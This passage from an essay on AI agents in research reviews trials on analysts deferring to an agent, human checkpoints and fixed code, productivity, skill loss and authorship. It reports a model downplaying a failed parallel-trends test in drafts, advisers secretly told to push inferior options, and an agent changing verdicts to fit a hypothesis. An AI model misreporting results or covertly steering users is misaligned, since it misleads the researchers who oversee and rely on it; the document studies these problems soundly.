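This agrees with the trial's main estimate that the agent's support for an option raised the chance of an analyst choosing it by 72 percentage points. On this reading, only about 28 per cent of the analysts' choices would have been the same whatever the agent advised.

The agent had less direct influence on the final recommendation. Its support for a recommendation raised the chance of an analyst making it by 17 percentage points, which was not statistically significant (p = 0.069). But Herdağdelen and colleagues could correctly predict 82 per cent of the recommendations to roll out or discontinue from just the coin flips on the four earlier decisions, compared with 61 per cent from always guessing the more common recommendation. This analysis was exploratory, but an analyst who accepts the agent's measure, method, coverage and weights has mostly determined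 the estimate, and her recommendation follows from the estimate. Her approval at the end therefore comes too late to give her control of the conclusion.

### What the analysts noticed

None of the analysts suspected that someone had assigned the agent's position, according to KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), a German account of the trial. Fifty-two per cent rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. Those who had followed the agent every time were as confident in their recommendation as everyone else.

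Participants accurately remembered most of their decisions, but their explanations for them were less reliable. When Herdağdelen and colleagues asked them to justify their choices, 77 per cent repeated at least one of the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word. Only 15 per cent mentioned the agent in any answer.

People had this blind spot before AI. The Transmitter describes an experiment in which researchers gave estate agents property listings with manipulated asking prices. The prices swayed the agents' valuations as much as they did undergraduates'. The students admitted this, but the agents mostly insisted that they had relied on the property and their professional judgement.

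Analysts could reasonably follow the agent, since both options were defensible and a good argument is a proper reason to change one's mind. But the agent had a good argument for whichever option the coin selected, and it rarely explained why a competent analyst might prefer the other one. On 77 per cent of the decisions, it stated its position before the analyst had taken one. On 39 per cent, the analyst neither took a position nor asked about alternatives. An analyst who had weighed both cases would usually have reached the same answer whichever option the agent argued for.

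Forming a view beforehand only partly protected analysts from being swayed by the agent. Analysts who had already taken a side switched 60 per cent of the time when the agent disagreed with them, 53 percentage points more often than when it agreed. Without the disagreement, they would seldom have switched.

The analysts also had some reason to trust the agent. Another 11 people in the trial chose to work without AI. The Chinese technology site IT之家 reports that 55 per cent of their analyses had serious flaws in method or code, compared with 6 per cent of those done with the agent, and that they took a median of 90 minutes, against 65 with the agent. This is weak evidence of how much the agent helped, because the group was self-selected and 55 per cent of it is only six people. Still, an analyst who has watched an agent write better code than her own may well start to trust its advice on everything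 else, even on questions where coding skill is no guide, such as whether the board cares more about its average member or its total harvest.

### Does experience help?

According to IT之家, the analysts' research experience, education, self-rated expertise and trust in AI did not reliably affect how far they followed the agent. With 50 people, the trial could have missed a moderate difference, but it does not support the idea that senior researchers are immune to the agent's influence.

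In *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work*, Ma and colleagues (2026) asked twenty professionals to think aloud while using an agent on a data science test that a large US company gives to job applicants. Participants who delegated more completed more of the test but were also more likely to produce invalid solutions. Experts more often broke the task into parts and scrutinised the agent's output, though they completed less of the test.

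These findings are compatible because the tasks differed. An expert can recognise an invalid solution, but a decision to weight farms by production is not invalid, and a reviewer looking for errors will accept either that decision or its opposite. Expertise does not always protect people from errors, either. The Transmitter also describes a study of 50 professional mammogram readers in which the six most skilled became worse at detecting difficult cancers when they used an automated aid.

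The trial's main limitation is that the agent was told to argue for one side. An ordinary agent may argue less forcefully, but it still favours some options over others. When the researchers ran the agent without assigning it a position, it chose the same five options in 91 per cent of runs. Many teams that follow the same model could therefore agree with each other without having considered the alternatives.

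The trial also used only one task, and the analysts knew the methods but not the subject. Nearly a third had at most two years' experience in analysis. A sociologist who has studied neighbourhoods for 20 years might be harder to persuade about how to define involvement, though perhaps not about how to calculate standard errors. The researchers registered their analysis plan only after the first 17 people had started, which left some room for choosing a favourable analysis, but hardly enough to produce a gap of 72 points. The trial also did not test a persuasive human colleague, who might have had just as much influence.

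In an experiment by Sabour, Liu and colleagues, described in Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026), 233 participants rated options for everyday financial and emotional problems before and after taking advice from an AI. Some of the AI advisers had secret instructions to promote an inferior option, and they multiplied the odds that people preferred it by between five and eight. Yet in the financial scenarios, 87 per cent of participants called one of the two misleading advisers helpful, and 79 per cent said the same of the other. A researcher's sense that an agent has been helpful is therefore a poor test of whether it has misled her.

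### Checkpoints that can stop a paper

Requiring human approval can be useful even if people easily adopt an agent's preferences. In an experiment from June 2026, far fewer defective papers got through when a workflow included human approval. However, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that having an overseer doesn't guarantee reliable oversight. Companies tell users to check an agent's work but give them almost no means of doing so.

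The experiment appears in *(Human) Attention Is (Still) All You Need*, by Chen Zhu, Xiaolu Wang and Weilong Zhang (a different Zhang from the sociologist who built scholar-skill). Their system has two safeguards. The first is that fixed code, which the language model can't alter, prepares the data and calculates the estimates, while the model proposes questions, criticises designs and writes. The second is the three human checkpoints, on the question, the identification strategy and publication.

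Zhu and colleagues compared 100 runs of this constrained system with 100 runs in which the same model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, wrote its own code and worked from start to finish without checkpoints. The runs used four datasets, including a large British health database and population registers from Qing-dynasty China. Three experts judged each result on three standards, and the majority decided.

| | Constrained runs | Unconstrained runs |
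|---|---|---|
| Question not feasible with the data | 17% | 63% |
| Identification strategy not credible | 35% | 69% |
| Text inconsistent with results or sources | 22% | 71% |
| Counted as a critical failure | 16% | 72% |

In the constrained column, 35 per cent of runs failed on identification but only 16 per cent counted as failures, because Zhu and colleagues counted a run as a failure only if a defective paper got past the last checkpoint. They scored a run as a success in containing the failure if the human withheld the paper because of a flaw. At least 19 of the 35 runs with weak identification must have ended with the paper withheld.

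The scoring makes sense from a reader's point of view, since a flawed paper that nobody publishes does little harm. But the unconstrained system could not withhold a paper, and a human who rejected everything would have had a failure rate of zero. The line on identification is a fairer comparison of the research itself, and there the share of weak designs roughly halved.

The constrained system seems to have produced more good papers as well as stopping bad ones. Of the 100 unconstrained runs, 28 had no critical failure. In the constrained group, between 26 and 65 runs met all three standards. The number is 26 if no run had more than one kind of defect (100 − 17 − 35 − 22), and 65 if every defective run had weak identification (100 − 35). It is probably nearer 65, because the three kinds of defect almost always occurred together in the unconstrained runs.

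The experts didn't know which system had produced each result, but a record that ended with a human refusing publication could only have come from the constrained system. The checkpoints also came with AI approval agents that the unconstrained runs lacked, so the checkpoints' benefits may not be due to human attention alone.

### Fixed code or human approval?

To separate the two safeguards, Zhu and colleagues ran the system another 80 times on two Chinese health surveys, with each safeguard switched on or off. The table gives the number of failures:

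| | With checkpoints | Without checkpoints |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed code | 4 of 20 (20%) | 7 of 20 (35%) |
| Code written by the model | 9 of 20 (45%) | 14 of 20 (70%) |

Fixed code appears to have helped more than checkpoints. With fixed code, 11 of 40 runs failed, compared with 23 of 40 without it, a gap that chance would rarely produce. With checkpoints, 13 of 40 runs failed, compared with 21 of 40 without them, which could more easily be luck. When the system already had fixed code, adding checkpoints prevented only three more failures in 20 runs. The scoring also favours checkpoints, because withholding a flawed paper counts as a success and only runs with a checkpoint can do that.

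Zhu and colleagues see tentative signs that the safeguards reinforce each other, because removing both raised the failure rate by 50 points, more than the 15 and 25 points from removing each separately. But in the same data, checkpoints reduced failures by 25 points without fixed code and by only 15 points with it, so in percentage points each safeguard partly substitutes for the other. In proportional terms their effects are roughly independent, and 20 runs per cell are too few to settle the question.

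One of the main runs shows how fixed code can help the person at a checkpoint. The system proposed to estimate whether a rural health insurance scheme in China had reduced inflammation, by comparing rural and urban residents before and after the scheme began. This design works only if the two groups would have followed parallel trends without the scheme. A fixed test showed that their trends had already diverged before it began (p < 0.001). In early drafts, the model played this result down and suggested that a smaller sample might fix the problem. In later rounds of review, it counted as a reason not to publish, and the human refused to approve the paper. Because the model couldn't change the test result, the person could check the model's argument against it.

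Another run asked whether a type of health insurance made older people use more outpatient care. People tended to join the insurance around retirement, and ill health can cause retirement, so ill health could also explain why members used more care. The model had used an advanced machine learning method that couldn't solve this problem. Successive reviews reduced the claim from causation to association, so a checkpoint can also lead to a more modest paper instead of a rejected one.

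The gap between the two systems was largest for the Qing-dynasty registers, where failures fell from 88 to 16 per cent, and smallest for a survey of Chinese adults over 45, where they fell from 64 to 20. A search of a medical literature database found two articles mentioning the registers and more than 5,000 mentioning the survey. This suggests that safeguards matter most when a model has seen little about the data in training, but four datasets are too few to establish that.

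### How much attention a checkpoint deserves

A researcher who has to approve everything will approve most of it without much thought. Zhu and colleagues therefore ask how she should divide her effort between a checkpoint on one block of work, such as the identification strategy, and general oversight of the whole project. Their model gives the best share for the checkpoint as

share = (1 ÷ a) × log(c × n × a ÷ z)

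where log is the natural logarithm and

- **c** describes how closely the agent's candidate outputs cluster in quality. It is high if they are all about equally good and low if a few are far better than the rest.
- **n** is the number of candidates the agent generates for that block before it selects one.
- **a** is how productive the researcher's effort is at the checkpoint.
- **z** is how productive her effort is in general oversight.

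The formula comes from a trade-off. The model assumes that candidates create a coordination burden, which grows with c and n and shrinks as she spends more effort at the checkpoint. Moving effort there reduces the burden but leaves less for general oversight. The best share is the one at which the benefit of moving a little more effort to the checkpoint equals the loss from reduced general oversight. If the formula gives a result below zero, the share is set to zero, and if the result is above one, the share is set to one.

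| c | n | a | z | c × n × a ÷ z | Share at the checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 20 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 1 | 4 | 2 | 4 | 0.35 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

These values are illustrative, not estimates from the experiment. In the first row, the agent offers five candidate strategies, which calls for three quarters of the researcher's effort at the checkpoint. In the second, it offers one candidate, and about a third is enough. In the third, checking is also less productive, and full automation of that block is optimal under the formula. The researcher would have no checkpoint there, though she would still oversee the whole project.

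When checking becomes more productive, she shouldn't always do more of it. If a rises from 4 to 8 in the first row, the share falls from 0.75 to 0.46, because she gets through the same work faster.

Researchers can't use the formula to calculate how many hours to spend, because nobody has measured a or z and they have no natural units. Nor is it evidence that checkpoints work, because that is an assumption of the model. How unfamiliar the data are to the language model also drops out of the formula, although Zhu and colleagues expect safeguards to matter most when the data are unfamiliar. The formula still shows how much depends on a. If a researcher approves whatever the agent recommends, a is close to zero, and following the formula would mean removing the checkpoint as a waste of her time. It would be better to change the checkpoint so that her attention achieves more.

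### Catching defects and making choices

The trial and the checkpoint experiment appear to disagree about whether human oversight works because they measured different things. Zhu and colleagues measured whether defective papers got through, while Herdağdelen and colleagues measured who made choices that involved no defect. A reviewer in the checkpoint experiment would have had no reason to fail an analysis for weighting farms either equally or by production.

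The same person can therefore catch an agent's errors and still adopt its preferences. This may have happened in the constrained runs, where the human approved a question and a strategy before seeing the estimates, but after the model had proposed the questions and assessed the design. Zhu and colleagues did not measure how long people spent at each checkpoint, what they looked at or whether different people would have disagreed. Their results are good evidence that the whole arrangement stops bad papers, but they show almost nothing about whose judgement shaped the good ones.

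A checkpoint meant to keep decisions in human hands has to do both jobs. The procedure below combines the safeguards from the checkpoint experiment with remedies for what went wrong in the trial. Nobody has tested the procedure as a whole.

| Step | Evidence so far |
|---|---|
| Decide before seeing the agent's recommendation | Not tested. The constrained system required decisions before the results, but not before the AI's advice |
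| Ask for the best case for each rival option | Not tested. The researchers behind the trial suggest it |
| Let fixed code run the agreed checks | Tested. Failures fell from 23 to 11 in 40 runs |
| Record the choice, the reasons and any change of mind | Not tested as a remedy for deference |
| Give a named person real power to reject | Tested together with the other checkpoints and the AI approval agents. Failures fell from 21 to 13 in 40 runs |

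Suppose an analyst has to decide how to weight the farms. Before she opens the agent, she writes down her choice, her reason and what would change her mind. She might prefer to weight by production because the cooperative earns its income from the crop. Writing this down takes two minutes and gives her a view of her own before she sees the agent's. It won't be enough by itself, because analysts in the trial often abandoned positions they had already taken.

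She should keep the note to herself at first. Models tend to agree with research ideas, so if she reveals her preference, the agent may supply arguments for it. The evidence on this is mixed. In *Do AI Coding Agents Homogenize Research?*, giving the agents a belief about immigration did not detectably shift their estimates. Claude Code changed its verdicts only when the researchers also told it to select results that fitted the hypothesis.

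Next, she asks for the strongest case for each option, at equal length and without a recommendation. Turner suggests putting such a request in the instruction file that an agent reads at the start of every session, so that it makes its choices explicit and explains why a competent analyst might choose differently. An agent with a strong default may still argue better for one side. On a decision that matters, she can ask a colleague who doesn't know her preference to read both cases.

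Reading both cases may also show that the decision isn't hers. One could argue for counting every farm equally because the cooperative serves its members, or for weighting farms by production because it sells a harvest. The board should decide which reason matters more, but in the trial the analysts and the agent decided. Academic researchers have no board to ask, though they often have a theory that specifies whose behaviour it is meant to explain, or a community that would have to live with the resulting policy.

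Once she has committed to her choices, the agent can run the alternatives. Four decisions with two options each make 16 combinations. If the gain is above the board's threshold in all 16, it matters little who chose the weights. If it is above the threshold in only some of them, she reports the result of her original choices, says which decisions would reverse it if made differently, and explains why she chose as she did.

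The record should contain her first note, the two cases, her final choice and the reason for any change. A note written before the conversation is better evidence of the agent's influence than anything she writes afterwards, since most analysts in the trial did not mention the agent in their explanations. She can also use the record to see whether her changes of mind mostly follow the agent, as they would if 14 out of 15 were in its direction.

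The record should also include what the agent did. Ai2's *Where scientists draw the line on AI agents*, based on interviews with 17 scientists, reports that scientists who hand over an analysis need to know which methods the agent used, which files it opened and whether anyone can reproduce the result. Developers often don't publish this kind of information. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) examined 24 automated research systems, mostly in computing, and found that 83 per cent came with published code but only 38 per cent with the random seeds or logs needed to reproduce a run.

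A research group could also measure its own deference by repeating the trial on a small scale. A colleague picks 20 minor decisions, each with two defensible options, and flips a coin to decide which option the agent will argue for. The analyst knows about the test but not how the coin landed each time. If she chooses the agent's option in 17 of the 20 decisions, which is about the rate in the trial, the probability of matching that many by luck is roughly one in 800. She then reviews those decisions with the arguments for both options in front of her before anyone uses the results. Knowing about the test will probably make her more careful than usual, so a low number of matches is less informative than a high one.

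The power to reject is the hardest part to reproduce outside an experiment. Each run in the checkpoint experiment took 20 to 25 minutes and cost about a dollar in computing, so refusing to publish wasted little time or money. A researcher who has spent two years and most of a grant will find it much harder to refuse. She should therefore put the most demanding checkpoint before data collection and agree with her co-authors what they will do if the design fails it. The person with the power to reject should not have a contract that depends on the paper being published.

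## What working with AI does to output, quality and skill

It takes time to write down a choice before consulting an agent, to read the case for each option and to check the code. Researchers could easily spare that time if agents helped them produce more and better research. Until recently, most of the evidence on whether agents do this came from comparing people who had chosen to use AI with people who hadn't. A randomised trial from December 2026 gives more reliable evidence. Social scientists who received a coding agent started more studies, but after six months they had not clearly produced more papers or better ones.

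### Four hundred researchers with Claude Code

Lyttelton, Massenkoff and Wilmers began the trial in March 2026, and Anthropic, which makes Claude Code, published it. *클로드 코드 받은 연구자, 프로젝트는 14% 늘었지만 논문 성과는 뚜렷한 차이 없었다*, a Korean account by 송 (2026), describes the trial's design. The team recruited 1,208 quantitative social scientists at US and Canadian universities and tracked separately the 248 who already used coding agents. Of the other 960, 400 received a tutorial and two months of free access to Claude Code, worth about $200, and 560 formed the control group. The team randomly assigned whole departments rather than individuals, which makes it less likely that people in the control group picked up the tool from a colleague.

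About four in five people in each group answered the six-month survey. The table compares both the 400 and the earlier adopters with the control group.

| | Researchers given Claude Code | Earlier adopters |
|---|---|---|
| Empirical projects started | 14% more | 24% more |
| Papers posted or submitted | 3.5% more (not significant) | 27% more |
| Graded quality of papers | 0.02 standard deviations higher (not significant) | 0.28 standard deviations higher |
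| Estimated effort behind papers | 0.05 standard deviations higher (not significant) | 0.24 standard deviations higher |

The line on papers combines working papers posted online with submissions and resubmissions to journals. Faisal (2026) reports in *Anthropic Gave 400 Scientists Claude Code* that Anthropic's Opus 5.5 graded the papers' quality on six dimensions. The model also estimated how much work each paper would have taken a competent team with tools from before 2023.

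For papers, the 95 per cent range runs from a fall of 6.4 per cent to a rise of 14.5 per cent, so the trial can't rule out that papers increased as much as projects did. It is evidence against a gain close to the tenfold one Hall has announced for academic research, at least for newcomers in their first six months.

Participants reported their own projects and papers, and they knew whether they had received the subscription. Someone with a new tool may count an afternoon spent exploring a dataset as a project, but she is less likely to report a paper she didn't submit. The rise in projects is therefore less reliable than the figure for submitted papers. The work was graded by an Anthropic model, which could be biased towards work done with an Anthropic product. Such a bias would have raised the scores of the group with access, but those scores hardly moved.

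MIT's business school paid for the trial, and Anthropic supplied the subscriptions and the computing for the analysis. Massenkoff works for Anthropic, and Wilmers took a paid job there during the study. These ties are less worrying because the result did not favour Anthropic's product.

The trial measures the effect of giving researchers access to an agent, not the effect of using one. After six months, 46 per cent of the group with access used agents regularly, but so did 27 per cent of the control group. Those who took up the tool may therefore have gained more than the averages suggest. 雷峰网's *Anthropic 最新研究：AI 救不起科研？*, a Chinese account, reports an analysis that uses the random draw to estimate the effect of use. Access added about 0.9 hours of use a day, and about three extra hours a day was associated with one extra project over six months. On these figures, access produced roughly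 0.3 extra projects per person, and each extra project took several hundred hours of use (though an agent can run while its user does something else).

### Faster coding, the same bottlenecks

Researchers with access used AI more than the control group did in the middle stages of a study. For their recent papers, 34 per cent had used it to clean data, compared with 25 per cent of controls. The figures were 42 and 35 per cent for analysis, and 39 and 28 per cent for robustness checks. The groups hardly differed in their use of AI for ideas or research design.

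Among researchers who didn't use coding agents, 56 per cent called getting data at least a moderate constraint on their work and 49 per cent said the same of writing, but only 34 per cent said it of cleaning and coding. Speeding up one stage has a limited effect on how many papers a researcher can write. Suppose a paper takes 200 working days, 40 of them on cleaning and coding. An agent that halves the time for cleaning and coding saves 20 days, so the researcher can write about 11 per cent more papers (200 ÷ 180). If cleaning and coding took no time at all, she could write 25 per cent more (200 ÷ 160).

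Even that assumes she spends the saved days on the rest of the paper. In the group with access, 55 per cent said coding had become faster or easier, but only 6 per cent said they had gained time to think or write. According to 雷峰网, the team found no sign that people had moved hours from coding to reading and writing. The researchers with access may have put the time into new projects, each of which would also need data and a written argument, so more work would pile up at the slow stages.

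In OpenAI's study of scientists who use ChatGPT, Liao and colleagues report that 98 per cent of survey respondents expect AI to speed up discovery in their field, most often because it completes research tasks faster. The access trial should temper some of these expectations. Many social scientists in the trial found their coding faster, but six months later it was hard to see a difference in their papers.

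It is equally plausible that the extra projects may still become papers but need more time, since a project that begins in March will rarely be ready for a journal by September. Lyttelton and colleagues also suspect that the tool narrowed what people tried. They gave participants an agent that runs in a terminal, a window for typing commands, where it may seem more natural to ask for help fixing a script than finding a dataset or drafting a discussion section. The trial didn't test this.

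雷峰网 also reports a practical obstacle from the working paper. Before researchers can delegate complex tasks, they have to write down what they know about the project, put the project into a form a model can read, and set up reliable checks on the results. The definition of a variable may be in a notebook, the reason for excluding some respondents may be in an email, and the history of the questionnaire may not be recorded anywhere. Two months is a short time to learn a tool and reorganise one's work around it.

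Among people who had spent more time on coding than on writing before the trial, access raised the output of papers by 23.6 per cent. This supports the bottleneck explanation, since an agent should help most with coding if that is their slowest stage. But the team hadn't registered this comparison in advance, and a trial of this size offers many subgroups to choose from, so the result needs repeating before anyone relies on it.

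### Why the volunteers look so productive

The earlier adopters did much better than the people who were randomly assigned the tool, and they had also looked good at the start. In the survey Anthropic published in May 2026, regular users of coding agents had started about 10 per cent more projects and posted about 75 per cent more working papers than others in the same discipline and at the same career stage, but they had not submitted more papers to journals.

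Comparisons like these mix the effect of the tool with differences between the people who use it and those who don't. Suppose that half of a group of 100 researchers write four papers a year, the other half write two, and using an agent doesn't change how many they write. If 30 of the more prolific researchers adopt the agent but only 10 of the others do, the adopters will average 3.5 papers a year and the rest about 2.7, so the adopters will look 31 per cent more productive.

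Researchers can adjust for what they have measured, such as discipline and career stage, but questionnaires seldom capture ambition or aptitude for computing. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) cites early measurements from larger datasets that link signs of generative AI use to 36 to 60 per cent higher preprint output, but those AI users also chose to use it, so the same unmeasured traits may explain some of the difference.

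Selection may explain only part of the gap between the earlier adopters and the newcomers. The earlier adopters used AI at more stages, including work with text, writing and revision, and had more practice. If those habits raise output, the newcomers could catch up as they acquire them. The trial can't show whether they do, because the earlier adopters chose their habits as well as the tool. A second trial could test this by giving everyone an agent and teaching a randomly chosen half to use it for finding data and revising drafts.

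### Do people and AI do better together?

AI systems can produce research in large volumes, but volume alone is a poor measure of progress. *AI for Auto-Research* (Kong, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes a system called FARS that produced 100 papers in 228 hours, and the system built by Schwartz and colleagues developed new extensions for 923 published economics articles. A more interesting claim for collaboration is that people and AI do better work together than either does alone.

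The best-known evidence comes from well before today's AI agents existed. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments that appeared between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, people and AI together did better than people alone but worse than the better of the two alone. They fell short of the better one on tasks that involved a decision and did relatively well on creating content. Adding the AI system tended to help when people were better at the task, but adding a person tended to hurt when the system was better.

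Combining a researcher's answers with an AI system's can give less accurate results than using the system alone. If the system answers a yes-or-no question correctly 90 per cent of the time and the researcher 80 per cent, and their mistakes are unrelated, both are right in 72 per cent of cases, only the system in 18 per cent and only the researcher in 8 per cent. They therefore disagree in 26 per cent of cases. If she settles these by tossing a coin, the pair is right 85 per cent of the time, more often than she is alone but less often than the system. To beat the system, she has to choose correctly in more than 18 of every 26 disagreements, or about 69 per cent. Someone who knows the task better than the AI probably also knows better when to overrule it.

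The closest test in social science is the reproducibility experiment by Brodeur and colleagues. They randomly assigned 288 researchers to 103 teams, which tried to reproduce published results, find coding errors and propose robustness checks. Some teams had no AI, some used ChatGPT as a helper, and some had to let ChatGPT lead with as little human guidance as possible. The 0.4 in the table comes from an earlier version of the study, *Comparing Human-Only, AI-Assisted, and AI-Led Teams on Assessing Research Reproducibility* (Brodeur, Valenta and colleagues, 2025).

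| | Human-only teams | AI-assisted teams | AI-led teams |
|---|---|---|---|
| Results reproduced | 94% | 91% | 37% |
| Major coding errors found | Significantly more than either other group | 0.4 more per team than AI-led teams | Fewest |
| Robustness checks | About as good as AI-assisted | About as good as human-only | Weaker |

The AI-led teams also took longer. The assisted teams gained nothing measurable from ChatGPT and missed more major errors. Based on the pattern in the older experiments, they should have gained, because people were much better at the task than the AI. Perhaps people with a chatbot read less of the code themselves.

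The first results of that experiment appeared in January 2025, so the teams used a chatbot rather than a modern coding agent. Brodeur and colleagues call the AI-led result a lower bound, and later systems have surpassed it on reproduction. In *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (2026), people working with agents did substantially better at reproducing computational results than people working alone. In 19 of 25 joint sessions, the agent did everything except two set-up steps that the organisers had reserved for a person. When something blocked the work, the agent recovered better than the human in 11 cases, worse in six and equally well in 22.

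That is a clear gain over people working alone, but it doesn't show that the pair does better than the agent alone. The agent did nearly all the work in most sessions, though people had to step in for 10 of the 30 obstacles in the joint sessions.

Agents can also rebuild an analysis when there is no code to rerun. *LLM-Assisted Replication for Quantitative Social Science* (2026) compares an AI system with a human team in replicating a 1996 article by Bryson. The team, which spent about 45 hours, was slightly more accurate on some demographic variables, while the AI system did better on the article's central finding and on reproducing a figure. The article left key details unclear, such as how to build its scale of racism, and the human team noticed that it was tempted to keep adjusting a variable until the numbers matched.

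Kohler, Zollikofer and colleagues (2026) had AI agents write new code for 48 social science papers, and the direction of the estimates agreed with the original more than 85 per cent of the time. Some failures were the agents' own errors, and others arose because the papers didn't describe their methods fully. Alizadeh, Mosleh and colleagues built 221 tasks from studies whose results either reproduce completely or can't be reproduced by anyone because data are missing, so that faulty materials wouldn't count against the agents. Claude Code and Codex could reproduce a large share of the findings.

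In the older experiment, people without AI had their clearest advantage on a different task, finding major errors in code. A successful reproduction can miss such errors, so the newer reproduction results don't overturn that finding, though a current agent might well do better at the task than ChatGPT did.

Evidence from medicine resembles the older pooled results. *Large Language Models in Clinical Trial Recruitment* cites an analysis by Liu and colleagues of 52 studies of clinicians working with AI. AI usually improved the clinicians' performance, but the pair outperformed both the clinician alone and the AI alone less often than expected. Pairs did better when clinicians considered the AI output alongside their own assessment than when one handed over to the other. This fits the advice to researchers to form their own view, although a choice of survey weights, unlike most diagnoses, often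 can't be judged right or wrong.

Kong and colleagues reviewed work up to June 2026 on the use of AI across the research process and concluded that collaboration under human control is most reliable. They found AI strongest on structured tasks whose results can be checked outside the system, and weakest on new ideas and scientific judgement. Their conclusion is sensible, but it is an interpretation of a scattered literature about systems that have since improved.

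The first premise in the case for collaboration, that a study drawing on both people and AI will usually be better, is therefore too broad. People often do better work with AI, but whether they improve on what AI can do alone depends on their having knowledge the system lacks, which may soon be rare on routine tasks. For questions of interpretation or importance, there is no agreed measure of whether people and AI did better together.

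### Learning with an assistant that does the work

People can add to an agent's work only if they have learned enough to question it. Anthropic's *How AI assistance impacts the formation of coding skills* (2026) provides the most direct evidence on whether AI gets in the way of such learning. In this randomised trial, 52 software developers, most of them early in their careers, had to complete two tasks with Trio, a Python library for running several operations at once. They knew Python but not Trio. One group could ask an AI assistant that was able to write the correct code, while the other worked without one. Both groups then took a quiz without AI.

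Developers who used the assistant scored 50 per cent on average, compared with 67 per cent for those who didn't. The gap was widest on questions about finding and fixing faults in code. The assistant saved about two minutes, a difference that could easily be due to chance, so the developers who used it learned less and worked hardly any faster.

How the developers used the assistant seems to have mattered a good deal. Those who mostly had it write or repair the code scored below 40 per cent on average. Those who asked it for explanations, or put conceptual questions to it and wrote the code themselves, scored 65 per cent or more, about as well as people with no AI. This doesn't establish that students should ask for explanations, because the developers were randomly assigned to work with or without AI but chose how to use it. Curious people may both ask more questions and learn more from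 anything.

The trial was also short, covered only one library, used a chat assistant, and tested people immediately afterwards. We can't infer from it what happens to a doctoral student over four years. A coding agent does more of the work than that assistant did, including fixing errors, so students probably learn less from using one unless they make an effort.

Researchers also learn by doing a task beside someone who has done it before. *LLMs and the Organization of Scientific Work* (Bianchini and Coroama, 2026) examines about 117,000 articles published in PLOS ONE from 2018 to 2025, using authors' statements of who did what. After ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, fewer authors took part in each activity than expected from the earlier trend, especially in developing the idea, carrying out the study and writing. Authors also did a narrower range of tasks, which overlapped less with those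 of their co-authors. These changes appeared mainly in new teams, while teams whose members had all worked together before changed little.

The comparison is based on dates rather than on which teams used AI, so other changes since 2022 may have contributed. If AI is part of the cause, students lose some of their co-authors' scrutiny, which output counts don't measure. When a student does the whole analysis with an agent, no co-author asks her why she dropped Poland from the analysis, and co-authors who never opened the data are poorly placed to challenge her.

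### Training researchers to supervise agents

Two proposals recur in this debate. Zhang, like Wu and colleagues, recommends that students do their early work without AI, while Heidari and Mohseni argue that examinations should test whether students understand their work. Heidari and Mohseni expect heavy reliance on AI to weaken the ability to challenge a claim, and to keep working without a particular system, more readily than the ability to explain a result.

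An examination that asks only for an explanation would therefore test the wrong thing, and a student can rehearse an explanation with a chatbot beforehand. An examiner could give her an unfamiliar analysis that runs without an error message but contains a bad merge and a doubtful comparison group, and an afternoon to find both without AI. A take-home test would not work, because agents do well on such tests. Singh and colleagues note this about the one the World Bank uses to hire research assistants.

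Defenders of AI can reply that it also teaches, besides writing code. A student who can ask it questions at any hour may learn more than one who waits two weeks for her supervisor to answer an email. The results for developers who asked for explanations give some support for this, though these developers did only about as well as those without AI. A fairer test would randomly assign students to an assistant that explains but does not write code, one that writes code, or no assistant, and examine them all a term later.

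Another reply, which Heidari and Mohseni partly accept, is that researchers have dropped old skills before and lost nothing by it. For example, no one asks doctoral students to calculate regressions by hand.

The dispute is then about which skills researchers can safely lose, and a reasonable test is whether a researcher needs the skill to notice that an agent has made a mistake. She doesn't need to be able to invert a matrix by hand to judge a regression. But if she has joined two data files herself, she will check the number of rows afterwards, because she once saw 2,000 respondents turn into 2,300. Someone who has only ever asked an agent to do it may not think to check.

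Doing early work without AI means producing fewer papers, and the access trial gives two different hints about how many fewer. On average, people without the free subscription had produced almost as many papers after six months as those with it. But the researchers who had spent more time on coding than on writing seemed to gain a good deal from an agent, and many doctoral students may be in that position. The people who would learn the most from writing code may therefore also lose the most papers by doing it. A student who expects employers to count her publications will hand the coding over to an agent unless everyone in her year has to follow the same rule. A department could limit the loss by asking each student to rebuild just one published article from the raw data by hand, then letting her use an agent for the rest of her degree.

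## Answering for the work: authorship, disclosure and peer review

Researchers who let an agent do most of a study still put their names on the paper, and by doing so they promise to answer for everything in it, including code they didn't write. Journals have few ways to check whether authors can keep that promise, and they now receive many more papers.

### What an author promises

The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE) offers its authorship criteria to all journals, not only medical ones. Under ICMJE's *Defining the Role of Authors and Contributors*, an author has to meet four conditions:

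1. She contributed substantially to the conception or design of the work, or to acquiring, analysing or interpreting the data.
2. She drafted the text or reviewed it critically for important intellectual content.
3. She approved the final version.
4. She agreed to be accountable for all aspects of the work, which means making sure that someone investigates and resolves any question about its accuracy or integrity.

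Anyone who meets only some of the authorship criteria gets an acknowledgement instead. Authors should also know which co-author is responsible for which part, and one of them should remain available after publication to answer criticism and requests for data.

A coding agent can arguably meet the first two conditions, since it can analyse data and draft text. It fails the fourth because, in ICMJE's view, a chatbot can't be responsible for the accuracy, integrity and originality of the work. The Committee on Publication Ethics (COPE) adds that AI tools are not legal entities, so they can't declare conflicts of interest or manage copyright and licence agreements. The World Association of Medical Editors (WAME) similarly says in *Chatbots, Generative AI, and Scholarly Manuscripts* that in most countries an author must be a legal person.

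The size of an AI's contribution therefore doesn't affect whether it can be listed as an author. The rules exclude an agent that did nine tenths of the work for the same reason they exclude one that corrected the spelling. Better models wouldn't change this, but a change in the law, or in whom researchers accept as members of their community, might. Bianchini and Coroama suspect that AI systems will become authors before long.

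Read strictly, the criteria can also leave an automated study with no eligible author. If agents carry out a whole study without human researchers, as in Project APE, a person who reviews the paper, approves it and accepts responsibility meets the last three conditions but not the first, which requires a substantial contribution to the research. She could meet it by choosing the question herself, since conception counts as a contribution, but typing one sentence into an agent is a weak basis for authorship.

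### Three ways to report AI's part

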